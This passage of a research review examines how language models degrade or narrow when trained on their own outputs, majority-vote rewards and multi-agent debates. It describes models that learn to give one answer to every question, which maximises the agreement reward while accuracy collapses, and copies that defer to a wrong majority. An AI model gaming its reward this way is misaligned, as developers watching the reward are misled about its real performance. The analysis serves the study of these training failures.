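Suppose, for example, that the original 20 answers include the rare answer once, and the developer adds nine more batches of 20 that all happen to miss it. The rare answer is then 1 in 200 of the pool, so later samples can still contain it. Each new batch also changes the pool less than the one before, because it makes up a smaller share of the total. The tenth batch, for instance, is only a tenth of the pool. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which no colour ever disappears.

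This remedy requires human data that contain the answer. Developers often use self-generated data for questions that no human has answered. For those questions, ordinary human text may keep the model's language varied without preventing the model from losing the right answer.

### Selecting what to imitate

Developers rarely train a model on everything it writes. They usually select the better outputs, so chance alone no longer determines which outputs become more common. If every selection follows the same preference, the outputs that fit it gain share in each generation until the others disappear. Selection can therefore improve a model while narrowing its range of outputs faster than chance alone would.

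Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that two conflicting preferences can prevent collapse. In their setup, a developer generates many candidate outputs, picks one of two preferences at random to choose among them, and trains the next version of the model on the selections. Each selection multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r is the score the chosen preference gives that output, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

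In the fence question, suppose one judge prefers 42 and another prefers 36, and each multiplies the odds of its preferred answer by about 20. If the first judge makes 70% of the selections, the share of 42 settles at about 72%, wherever it started. If a judge made fewer than about 5% of the selections, its preferred answer would eventually disappear. The theorem also requires that both kinds of output exist at the start and that outputs neither judge favours become less common.

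Conflicting preferences thus preserve variety, but the final shares depend on how often each judge decides and how strongly it prefers its favourite, not on which judge is right. Two judges with different mistakes would preserve both.

### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the observed diversity loss may come from a software setting. Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small base model, for three generations on its own continuations of Wikipedia text. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. This fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 with one setting, but ended at 0.95 after they changed a single line of the script.

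The line controlled the seed, a number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. To pick a token, the serving software vLLM divides each candidate's probability by a random number and picks the candidate with the largest result. When a developer gives every request in a batch the same seed, the requests all get the same random numbers at each position in their texts. A token that gets a small random number is then chosen in many unrelated texts at once. Training makes that token more probable, and if the same seed is used in the next generation, the token is chosen again by a wider margin.

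| Random draws | Unique sequences after three generations, StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all requests and in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Same for all requests, new in every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Different for each request, same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Different for each request, new in every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity fell quickly only when the seed was both shared and repeated. The same contrast appeared in all seven models that lost diversity quickly under the repeated seed. Part of the effect remained in the weights. When Liu and Han sampled from the trained StableLM-2-1.6B with separate seeds, 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had earlier filled every sample.

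The repeated seed does not fully explain model collapse. Without it, five of eight models still drifted slowly, as the theory of accumulating errors predicts, and three became incoherent even though their word sequences stayed varied. The fast loss also disappeared at a temperature of 0.7. If developers send the same prompt to several copies of a model as separate requests with the same seed, the copies should give nearly identical replies, and their agreement would carry no information.

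### Several models that train on one another

When several models learn from one another's output, errors can spread between them. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents each model as a point in a network. In every round, each model trains on its own real data plus a weighted mixture of synthetic data from itself and others.

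Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how much a disturbance in the synthetic data it receives changes the model. The factor tends to grow with the amount of synthetic data. If two models receive synthetic data only from each other, small disturbances die out when the product of their factors is below 1. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.75, so a stable model can compensate for an unstable one. In larger networks, whether small disturbances die out depends on how they accumulate around closed loops of models.

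A stable network can still lose variety, because shared synthetic data makes the models more alike. Suppose an answer makes up 10% of one model's human data and 50% of another's. If each model trains on equal parts of its own human data and the other's output, and reproduces the mixture exactly, the answer's shares settle at 23% and 37%, which narrows the gap from 40 percentage points to 13.

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial data points and small images, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. Copies with the same weights and data start with no such differences to lose. The result matters more if a developer trains copies separately for different roles, such as solving and reviewing, and hopes they will keep different views.

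### Why a majority reward favours the initial majority

The second kind of loop replaces imitation with a reward for matching the majority vote among the model's separate answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trained models this way on the unlabelled questions from the same tests that were then used to score them.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect on a single question. Let p be the share of the majority answer. An idealised training round multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by some factor g greater than 1, leaves the others alone, and rescales:

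new share = pg/(pg + 1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by g, whether or not that answer is correct. The probabilities of all other answers shrink in the same proportion, including that of the correct answer if it is in the minority.

Suppose a model answers 36 to the fence question 60% of the time and 42 the rest of the time, and g is 1.5. The share of 36 rises to 69% after one round, 92% after five and 99% after ten. If 42 had started at 60%, its share would have risen just as fast.

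Actual training takes smaller steps. He and colleagues prove that the majority's share still converges to 100% if every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. The second condition can fail in small groups. With three samples, 42 wins the vote 35% of the time, and training then moves the model toward 42, the correct answer. With 31 samples, 42 wins only about one time in eight. Since 36 wins more often in either case, training moves the model toward 36 on average.

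He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its most probable answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Where the early gains come from

Strengthening a model's existing preferences can raise its accuracy substantially. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on 70 questions, and 20% of the time on 30 others where most of its wrong answers are the same. Its average accuracy is 48%. If it learns to always give its most common answer to each question, it gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so its accuracy rises to 70%. The gain comes entirely from questions it already answered correctly more often than not, and the model loses the correct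 answers it sometimes gave to the other 30.

The percentages of correct answers below, reported for Qwen2.5-7B in *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), show the rough size of the measured gains. Both kinds of training used the test questions themselves, so the last column is an upper limit and does not measure how well the model handles new questions.

| Test | Before training | Trained with majority labels | Trained with correct labels |
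|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

Gains also appear on new questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, using the majority answer among 32 attempts at each problem as the label. On tests not used in training, the model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of the collections, the peak matched the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers.

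Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. If the label is 36 and the right answer is 42, a sampled answer of 30 correctly earns 0 because it is also wrong. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which puts such rewards in the model's prompt without changing its weights, calls this a "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, only 16.6% of the majority labels were correct, but 71.7% of the rewards were.

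These lucky rewards depend on the model's errors being scattered. If the wrong majority answer has a 20% share and the correct answer 5%, the reward is wrong for those 25% of samples and right for the other 75%, which are wrong answers that go unrewarded. If training raises the majority answer's share to 90%, at most 10% of the rewards can be right. Yang, Xia and colleagues therefore regard the lucky rewards as part of the problem. In their runs on AIME 2024, agreement grew much faster with majority labels than with correct ones, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its upper limit.

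### How wrong labels can cancel out

Strengthening the model's existing preference on each question cannot explain all of the gains. In the original TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on MATH-500 with a single answer after training than with a majority vote among 64 answers before training. Training must therefore have changed the majority answer from wrong to right on some questions.

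Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this effect to the weights that all questions share. A training step adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the total to one network. At typical batch sizes, the change in the model's output on a question came almost entirely from the other questions, with the question's own gradient accounting for less than 1%.

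Wrong labels therefore do lasting damage only if they push the model in a common direction. A hundred one-unit pushes in the same direction add up to 100 units, but in unrelated directions they partly cancel and add up to only about 10. Correct labels do share a direction, presumably because good reasoning is similar across problems, whereas the errors in majority labels pointed in almost unrelated directions.

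In the first batch that Wilson and colleagues used to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority label was wrong for 76 of 256 questions. The combined update still moved the model toward the correct answer on 82% of those 76. The model also improved on questions outside the training data. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as would be expected from drawing new samples without training.

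In a further test, Wilson and colleagues varied the pattern of errors but kept their number fixed. They compared the direction of each update with its direction under correct labels, on a scale from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the similarity stayed at about 1. When they chose which 20% to reverse by response length, it fell to 0.29, and when they reversed about 30% this way, it fell to −0.13. Errors with a shared cause could therefore make the model worse, even at a moderate number that did little harm when the errors were unrelated.

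Over a full run, training with majority labels still improved accuracy less than training with correct labels. On MATH-500, a vote among 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with majority labels and 84.5% with correct labels. The errors at successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated somewhat faster than random errors would. These runs lasted only about 20 steps, too short to show what happens when training continues.

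### One answer to every question

Accuracy often falls in longer runs. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on new questions rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training on correct answers kept improving the model over the same period. As accuracy collapsed, the majority reward jumped toward its maximum because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

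Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw a similar collapse outside mathematics when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority labels. The model improved briefly, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

The derivation for a single question does not predict this outcome, since one answer can hardly have been the initial majority answer to so many different questions. The outcome again depends on the shared weights, which let a shortcut spread from one question to another just as they do good reasoning. Any answer earns the full reward if all samples give it, and one answer for everything is easier to learn than a separate solution to each problem. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), a small Qwen model similarly settled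 on the same letter for most of 64 multiple-choice questions.

The majority reward causes this collapse by favouring agreement, whereas imitation causes collapse by losing answers through chance, and on average it favours none of them. The majority reward keeps rising while the model gets worse, so a developer who watches only the reward will see apparent progress.

He and colleagues tried many settings for majority rewards and for four rewards based on confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The step counts in these studies are not directly comparable, because the models, batch sizes and data differ, but they all far exceed the 20 steps in which Wilson and colleagues found wrong labels cancelling out. Wrong labels could therefore cancel out early in a training run that later collapses.

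The results also depend on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues found that majority labels helped only models with specialised mathematical training. A small Llama base model benefited from them after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on final solutions alone. The researchers connect this to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. A model that can reach an answer without valid reasoning loses less when it stops reasoning.

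### Stopping before the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to avoid the collapse. The simplest was to stop training before it happened. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a small set of questions with known answers, amounting to 1% of the training data, was enough to determine when to stop. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. They could identify these problems without knowing the correct answers by choosing those on which the model gave the most consistent answers before this training.

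They also took all the majority labels from the untrained model and kept them fixed. Because these labels do not change during training, a model gains nothing by giving the same answer to every question. Training became more stable and reached a similar accuracy. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the improvement that correct labels would have brought. Fixed labels may therefore make training safer but somewhat slower, though the two studies used different models and measures.

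Small sets of questions are safer for a different reason: training on them effectively ends early. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave a single answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all samples for a question agree, training on that question no longer changes the model. In a large collection, the model keeps meeting new questions on which its samples still disagree, and each one rewards it for finding a general way to make them agree.

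### Keeping a minority answer alive

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can eliminate correct answers that started in the minority, even when average accuracy rises. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to monitor each problem for this without knowing the right answer. The method tracks the leading answer's share and how often the leading answer has recently changed, and intervenes when these measures suggest that a correct answer is at risk of being lost.

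A more common approach is to reward exploration, for instance by paying a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang work out how large the bonus must be. Suppose n of G samples give a certain answer, and each of them earns c × ln(G/n) on top of the majority reward. Near collapse, G − 1 samples give the leading answer and one gives another. The leading answer earns 1 + c × ln(G/(G − 1)), and the rare one earns c × ln G. The rare answer earns more if

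c > 1/ln(G − 1).

GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, divides each answer's training signal by the spread of rewards in its group. For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51 if the developer adds the bonus to the reward before this division. If the developer adds the bonus afterward, it has to be about two to three times as large.

The bonus can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but cannot make it the majority, because it favors whichever answer is rarer in the group. In a group with answers of 42, 36 and 36, a bonus with c = 2 gives each 36 a total of 1.81 and the 42 a total of 2.20, so 42 becomes more common. When a later group contains 42, 42 and 36, the same bonus helps 36 by the same amount. The two answers drift toward equal shares and stay there.

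Hwang and Hwang prove the general version for a single question. If a rule treats all answers alike, two answers that became equally probable would change by the same amount from then on, so neither could overtake the other. The proof covers any bonus that depends only on how common an answer is, and any pull toward equal probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature does even less, because it changes only how fast the model collapses.

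They tested the bonus on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial leading answer was wrong on half. A problem has collapsed when at least 95% of the answers to it are the same. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems that could still collapse had done so, compared with at most 2% with c = 0.6. The next table gives accuracy in percent.

| Measure | Untrained model | Majority reward | Majority reward with bonus |
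|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | not given | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| A separate scoring model picks a right answer from 32 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The bonus preserved many more correct answers but removed almost all of the gain in single-answer accuracy. A separate scoring model gave better results when selecting from the untrained model's answers than from either trained model's. On these deliberately difficult problems, a developer with a good way of selecting answers would have done best not to train on the majority answers.

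To overturn a wrong majority, training needs a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, which an outside check can supply. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains votes in each round of training, and how checking answers with software tools can correct the label. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the majority answer and rewards it only if a formal proof confirms it. When no proof confirmed the answer, rewarding it anyway led to results 4.8 points worse than giving no reward, and also worse than using majority labels with no proof check.

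### What changes when the copies can argue

The results on imitation also apply to dialogue, with one important exception. With or without discussion, a correct answer missing from the sampled transcripts is missing from the training data. But discussion can produce answers that none of the copies gave at first, as Du and colleagues saw in some of their debates. An answer that disappears from the first drafts can therefore return, which cannot happen when a model only imitates separate answers.

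The formula for the majority reward also still applies, but it now uses the majority after discussion. In the fence example, with 36 at 60% and 42 at 40%, a vote among three separate answers produces the wrong label 65% of the time. For 42 to become the more frequent label, discussion would have to overturn at least 23% of the wrong majorities, even if it never overturned a right one. That is well above the rate in the experiments on relations among agents described earlier, where a wrong 2–1 majority became a correct consensus less than 5% of the time.

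The proof that a minority answer can never overtake the majority does not apply when copies discuss their answers. It assumes that training treats all answers alike, but an argument can favor one answer by showing why the answer to the fence problem is 42 and not 36. Hao and colleagues' copies had a slight tendency to move toward correct answers. If discussion strengthens that tendency, a model could learn something from majority labels taken after a debate that it could not learn from a vote on separate answers.

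Arguments can also push copies toward the wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong labels are most harmful when they have a common cause, such as the length of the response. If copies tend to follow the longest or most confident message on every question, discussion could turn unrelated mistakes into mistakes with a common cause. Majority labels would then harm training more after a debate than before it, even if the number of wrong labels stayed the same. None of these studies measured this, because they generated each sample without showing the model the others.

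Discussion does not remove the incentive to give the same answer to every question either. Copies of a model that do this agree before they read one another's answers and still agree afterwards, so they earn the full majority reward without examining any arguments. Developers who train on debates with majority labels therefore need the same safeguard as those who train on separate answers, namely a set of questions with known answers, so that they can see if accuracy falls while the reward is still rising.

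## Training on debates labelled by the copies' own majority

Training on debates, with the majority's answer as the label, has usually made models more accurate. It has also made copies of some models agree far more often, which could mean that they reason better or that they follow one another more. Some of the gain in accuracy remains when a trained copy answers alone, so conformity cannot explain all of it. But none of the three main studies of such training measured how often a trained copy gives up a right answer because most of its peers are wrong.

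### Turning a debate into training data

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained separate models to answer and to revise. They began with six copies of one model, three called generators and three called critics. For each question, the procedure was:

1. Each generator writes a first answer.
2. Each critic receives a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer.
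3. The majority among the revised answers becomes the label.
4. Each generator learns to imitate those of its own first answers that match the label.
5. Each critic learns to imitate the debates in which its own revised answer matches the label.

Every copy trains on different text, so the six copies gradually become six different models.

Subramaniam and colleagues wanted critics to learn both to fix wrong answers and to keep right ones, so they trained them on two kinds of debate. In the first, which they count as a correction, the agent's first answer differed from the label and its last answer matched it. In the second, the agent gave the label's answer throughout. Corrections make up a fraction w of the data, but the researchers do not report the value of w.

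However, the majority decides what counts as right. In the fence debate, answers of 42, 36 and 36 became 36, 36 and 36, and the first agent's switch enters the data as a correction even though 36 is wrong. The second and third generators learn to imitate their wrong first answers, and the first generator learns nothing from this question. An agent whose final answer differs from the majority's never appears in the critics' data, even when it is right. A critic can therefore learn from this data to change its answer or to keep one that ends up in the majority, but not to remain in the minority.

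In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the debates before training on them. They found that when three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B debated with the usual prompt, agents switched to a peer's wrong answer without adding any reasoning in 28% of debates. Agents also tended to prefer the longer of two explanations.

In their new prompt, the researchers ask each agent to reflect, critique and refine. By their description, the agent must explain why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in each of two peers' explanations, and change its answer only if it can add a new reasoning step. The wording in their appendix is looser. Agents must look for errors in every solution and explain why they defend, correct or drop an answer, but they don't have to make a set number of criticisms or add a new step. With the prompt alone and no training, the rate of copying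 fell from 28% to 13% on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the school mathematics test GSM8K.

These debates stop when all agents agree, or after five rounds. A single model then trains on the results by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the consensus, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120).

Length is measured in tokens. The format and length terms add up to at most 1, so a response that matches the consensus always gets a higher reward than one that does not. If the copies have settled on 36, a correctly formatted response of 120 tokens gets a reward of 2.68 for answering 36 and 0.68 for answering 42. The trained model then replaces its earlier version in the debates, and the cycle can start again.

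### When the dissenting answer is the rejected one

Samanta and colleagues call their method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. They trained four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each on 1,500 questions from a mathematics test, and evaluated them on 500 others. Most of their best results came from preference learning.

Let y⁺ be a response that gives the majority's answer and y⁻ a response that gives another answer. The prompt x contains the question and the peers' earlier answers. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) its probability under the model before training. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

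−ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is usually 0.1. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the majority response gains on the dissenting one.

If the first copy in the fence debate keeps its correct answer of 42, its response is the rejected one in two pairs, each with a different 36 response. At the start of training, both logarithms in the loss are zero, so the loss for each pair is ln 2 (about 0.69). Each pair pushes the log-probability of its 36 response up with a strength of β/2 = 0.05 and that of the 42 response down with the same strength. The 42 response is in both pairs, so the total downward push on it is 0.10, twice the upward push on either 36 response.

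The loss can also fall if only the dissenting response becomes less probable. Halving the probability of the 42 response, while leaving the probabilities of the 36 responses unchanged, lowers the loss for each pair to 0.66. Similarly, in Samanta and colleagues' training runs, dissenting responses became much less probable while the probability of majority responses changed little.

One of their debates among untrained copies shows how majority labelling could go wrong. The copies had to work out when two travellers must leave home for an 8 pm flight, given a one-hour journey and check-in two hours before departure. They first answered 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm, which is correct. After reading the other answers, the first copy switched to 9 pm, making that the majority answer. The third kept its answer and explained that the others were adding the travel time to the departure time when they should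 have been working backwards. The majority label makes this response the rejected one, although both its answer and its criticism are correct.

Dissenting responses are usually wrong. Across 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses and 28.1% of dissenting ones were correct. Making dissent rarer therefore removes more errors than right answers on average, but it trains the agents towards a wrong answer whenever the dissenter is right.

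Samanta and colleagues also tried KTO, a method that marks individual responses as good or bad without pairing them. If all three copies agree on a wrong answer, they produce no pairs, but their agreement still affects training under KTO because all three responses of "36" count as good examples.

### How far accuracy rose

The next table gives example accuracies, in percent, before and after one cycle of debate and training. MATH is a collection of competition problems.

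| Study | Model and test | What the test scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramaniam and colleagues | Phi-3, MATH | Vote after debate | 53.4 | 58.8 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Plus | Single answer | 42.0 | 55.9 |
| Samanta and colleagues | Qwen-2B, GSM8K | Single answer | 23.0 | 43.9 |
| Samanta and colleagues | Qwen-2B, GSM8K | Vote after debate | 49.6 | 58.5 |
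| Samanta and colleagues | Llama-8B, MATH | Single answer | 22.9 | 46.0 |
| Samanta and colleagues | Llama-8B, MATH | Vote after debate | 32.8 | 59.7 |

Subramaniam and colleagues trained on only 500 questions per test, but training still gave all four of their models higher scores than debate without training on arithmetic, GSM8K and an easier selection of MATH. Apart from GPT-3.5, every model trained in the three studies had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that developers now use.

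Some of the gains look smaller against a stricter baseline that Srivastava and colleagues also report, a simple vote among three answers from each untrained model. On GSM-Plus, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than this vote by 4.4 points on average, but on GSM8K the vote was more accurate for five of the six models. The trained models' GSM8K scores are also somewhat inflated, because for five of the six, the main results give the highest score from six training settings, all evaluated on the test questions. A developer without the answers to those questions could not have picked the best setting this way.

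The studies differ on which training method works best. Srivastava and colleagues got the highest accuracy from reinforcement learning, while Samanta and colleagues usually got it from preference learning. Both found supervised fine-tuning less effective and sometimes harmful. Imitating the majority's responses lowered Llama-8B's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 57.9% to 42.1%.

### One model declines while several keep improving

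Training several models separately helped mainly when Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the cycle. After one cycle, Phi-3 trained this way scored 58.8% on MATH, and debates among copies of a single trained Phi-3 scored 56.8%. These results are close, as each figure has an uncertainty of about two points. The single model's accuracy peaked after that first cycle and then declined. With separate training, Phi-3 reached 66.0% after five cycles, and Mistral rose from 22.5% after one cycle to 28.2% after five.

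The researchers attribute the later difference to variety, which they measured in four ways:

- how improbable the other critics' responses are under one critic's own probabilities;
- how different the texts of the responses are, according to another language model's numerical representations of them;
- how far apart the agents' responses are in probability, as estimated by a third model;
- what share of the agents give an answer other than the majority's.

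With separately trained models, the first measure rose from cycle to cycle and the other three held up. With the single trained model, the difference between texts and the share of dissenting answers dropped sharply. The researchers measured that model's dissent by sampling three separate answers without any discussion, so the drop in dissent came from the model itself becoming more uniform, not from peer influence. The loss of variety and falling accuracy are consistent with a growing shared error, but the study did not count how often the copies gave the same wrong answer.

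Subramaniam and colleagues use a small mathematical model with three topics to show how separate language models might come to differ. Each language model trains on the questions it answers correctly, so it improves most at the topic where it is already slightly better, at the expense of its other skills. If its skills start at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the largest reaches 0.56 after five cycles and 0.89 after ten. Since chance decides which skill leads early, different models can end up specialising in different topics. Specialisation alone would not improve a vote, because two non-specialists could outvote the specialist on its own topic. The group also needs critics that can recognise the better answer. Removing the critics lowered Llama-3's accuracy on MATH from 57.4% to 50.5%.

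Ways of adding variety with less training worked less well. Giving each copy a role label in its prompt, without training, left Llama-3 at 50.8%, about the same as ordinary debate. Sampling a single trained model at a high temperature also did worse than training separate models.

In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, a second cycle helped little and often did harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus, though it remained well above its starting accuracy. Lower sampling temperatures reduced such losses. On GSM8K, the model lost 2.0 points in the second cycle at a temperature of 1.0 but gained 3.3 at zero. The researchers also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the model, which is zero when both assign the same probabilities to their outputs. It was 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.19 at 0.4 and 0.11 at zero, so the new version stayed closer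 to the old one when sampling was less random.

Lower temperature did not reliably protect models in long runs. After 10,000 training steps on GSM8K, still in the first cycle, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.2% at a temperature of 0.8 but only 0.15% at 0.2. Llama-3.2-3B fell to about 3% at both temperatures. On GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-1.5B did better at the lower temperature, scoring 55.9% at 0.2 but dropping to 19.0% at 0.8. These failures resemble the collapse under majority rewards described earlier, but the cause may differ, because the debates set the labels before each training cycle. Srivastava and colleagues describe the failures as forgetting and do not report what the failed models wrote.

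Samanta and colleagues ran three cycles of training. Most of the improvement came in the first, while later cycles typically added one to three percentage points and occasionally lowered accuracy. For Llama-3B on GSM8K, the accuracy of the vote after debate was 65.6% before training and 72.0%, 74.6% and 70.8% after the first, second and third cycles.

### Agreement rose before the copies read one another

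Samanta and colleagues report the clearest rise in agreement for Qwen-2B on GSM8K. Three copies ended their debates unanimously on 13.4% of questions before training and 43.4% after. The share of debates in which no two copies agreed fell from 45.6% to 19.8%.

Much of this agreement existed before any discussion. The three trained copies gave the same answer on 27.2% of questions before reading one another's responses, about twice the rate that untrained copies reached at the end of a debate. A single copy's accuracy also nearly doubled. Deference cannot explain either change, because the copies had not seen any other copy's answer.

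Reading one another's responses then raised unanimity by another 16 points. In one training run, it also raised the average accuracy of individual copies from 44.2% to 54.7%. This part of the gain could come from better judgement, deference, or both. Suppose three copies are each right 60% of the time, independently, and all wrong copies give the same answer. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time, so copies that always adopt its answer reach that accuracy without judging any arguments. A count of unanimous wrong answers before and after training would help distinguish deference from better judgement, but Samanta and colleagues do not give one.

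After training, the share of MATH questions with at least one correct answer in 20 samples rose by 22.4 percentage points. If training had only shifted probability from minority answers to the majority answer, correct minority answers would have become harder to find. Training therefore did not, at least overall, narrow the models to their most common answers at the expense of correct ones. Some of the rise may have come from fewer responses being cut off at the 256-token limit.

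### Short answers and strict formats

The token limit affects agreement as well as accuracy. A response that stops before reaching an answer cannot match the majority, so training on majority labels teaches a model to finish within the limit. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share of unreadable answers fell from 13.8% to 0.6%, although an appendix gives the starting figure as 11%.

Samanta and colleagues tested some trained models again with room for complete responses. The results vary widely:

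| Model and test | Gain with 256 tokens | Gain with more room |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.8 points | 24.7 points (2,048 tokens) |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 15.2 points | 6.2 points (2,048 tokens) |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 10.8 points | −0.2 points (512 tokens) |

The researchers attribute 98% of the 10.8-point gain in the last row to better reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the gain disappeared when the limit doubled. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, however, most of the gain remained, so learning to finish within the limit cannot account for all of the improvement.

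Formatting explains some of the largest gains on other subjects, because the scoring software accepted only answers in a particular format. On a test of everyday common sense, Qwen-2B improved by 59.6 points, of which 38.2 came from questions it had previously answered correctly but in the wrong format. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.4% to 16.7%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

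### Majority labels compared with correct ones

Majority labels did about as well as correct labels in experiments by Samanta and colleagues. Across four models and two tests, accuracy after debate averaged 62.5% when preference learning used majority labels and 62.0% when it used correct ones. Differences in individual comparisons ranged from 6.8 points in favour of majority labels to 4.6 points in favour of correct ones.

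This is weaker support for majority labels than it seems. Both kinds of label reward a model for finishing its answer in the right format, which was a large part of what these models had to learn. Training with correct labels was also unstable in some cases. With KTO, it lowered Llama-3B's debate accuracy on MATH from 37.8% to 15.8%, while majority labels raised it to 51.8%. Such a large drop suggests a problem with the training settings, since the correct labels had no errors to mislead the model.

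The comparison also covers just one cycle. In the longer runs without discussion described earlier, models trained with correct labels kept improving after those trained with majority rewards had got worse. Similar results after one cycle therefore do not show that the two kinds of label would remain equally good over more cycles.

### What the discussion contributed

A vote among separate answers can also supply majority labels, so a developer needs to know whether holding a debate first is worth the extra computation. Samanta and colleagues trained models on both kinds of data using preference learning. Training on debates gave higher single-answer accuracy in all eight combinations of model and test, by about 7.5 points on average. This is good evidence that debates make better training data for these models. But the labels, responses and prompts all differed between the two kinds of data,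 so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

Llama-8B learned to benefit from discussion on MATH when its training prompts included peers' messages. The untrained copies averaged 22.9% accuracy before reading one another's messages and 22.5% after. Reading raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.5% in copies trained without peers' messages, and from 46.4% to 57.8% in copies trained with them. The latter may have learned to judge their peers' arguments, or to follow the more common answer. But in Phi-4B copies trained with peers' messages, reading lowered average accuracy on MATH from 36.3% to 34.7%.

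Srivastava and colleagues trained three Qwen models either on all questions or only on those where the agents had initially disagreed. Including the questions with immediate agreement raised accuracy on GSM-Plus by 4.4 points on average, but it also gave the models more training data, which could explain the difference.

### Do trained copies give in to a wrong majority?

None of the three studies reports how often trained agents abandon a right answer when most of their peers are wrong. Subramaniam and colleagues measured accuracy and variety, and Samanta and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement. Srivastava and colleagues counted changes between right and wrong answers, but only for untrained models. In debates among three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,400 GSM-Plus questions, for example, they recorded 446 changes from right to wrong and 995 from wrong to right. For debates among trained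 models, they report only final accuracy.

Those accuracy figures still allow an indirect check. Without random sampling, identical copies give the same answer and have nothing to debate, so subtracting their accuracy from that of an ordinary debate roughly measures what debate adds. The table shows this difference in percentage points, before and after one training cycle.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | GSM-Plus, before | GSM-Plus, after |
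|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +8.5 | −2.7 | +5.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.4 | +0.8 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.7 | +0.3 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

Debate added about 2.6 points on average before training and subtracted 0.7 afterwards. The figures before training come from debates among three copies. Srivastava and colleagues do not say how many copies debated after training, but using their two-copy debates as the baseline gives a similar result.

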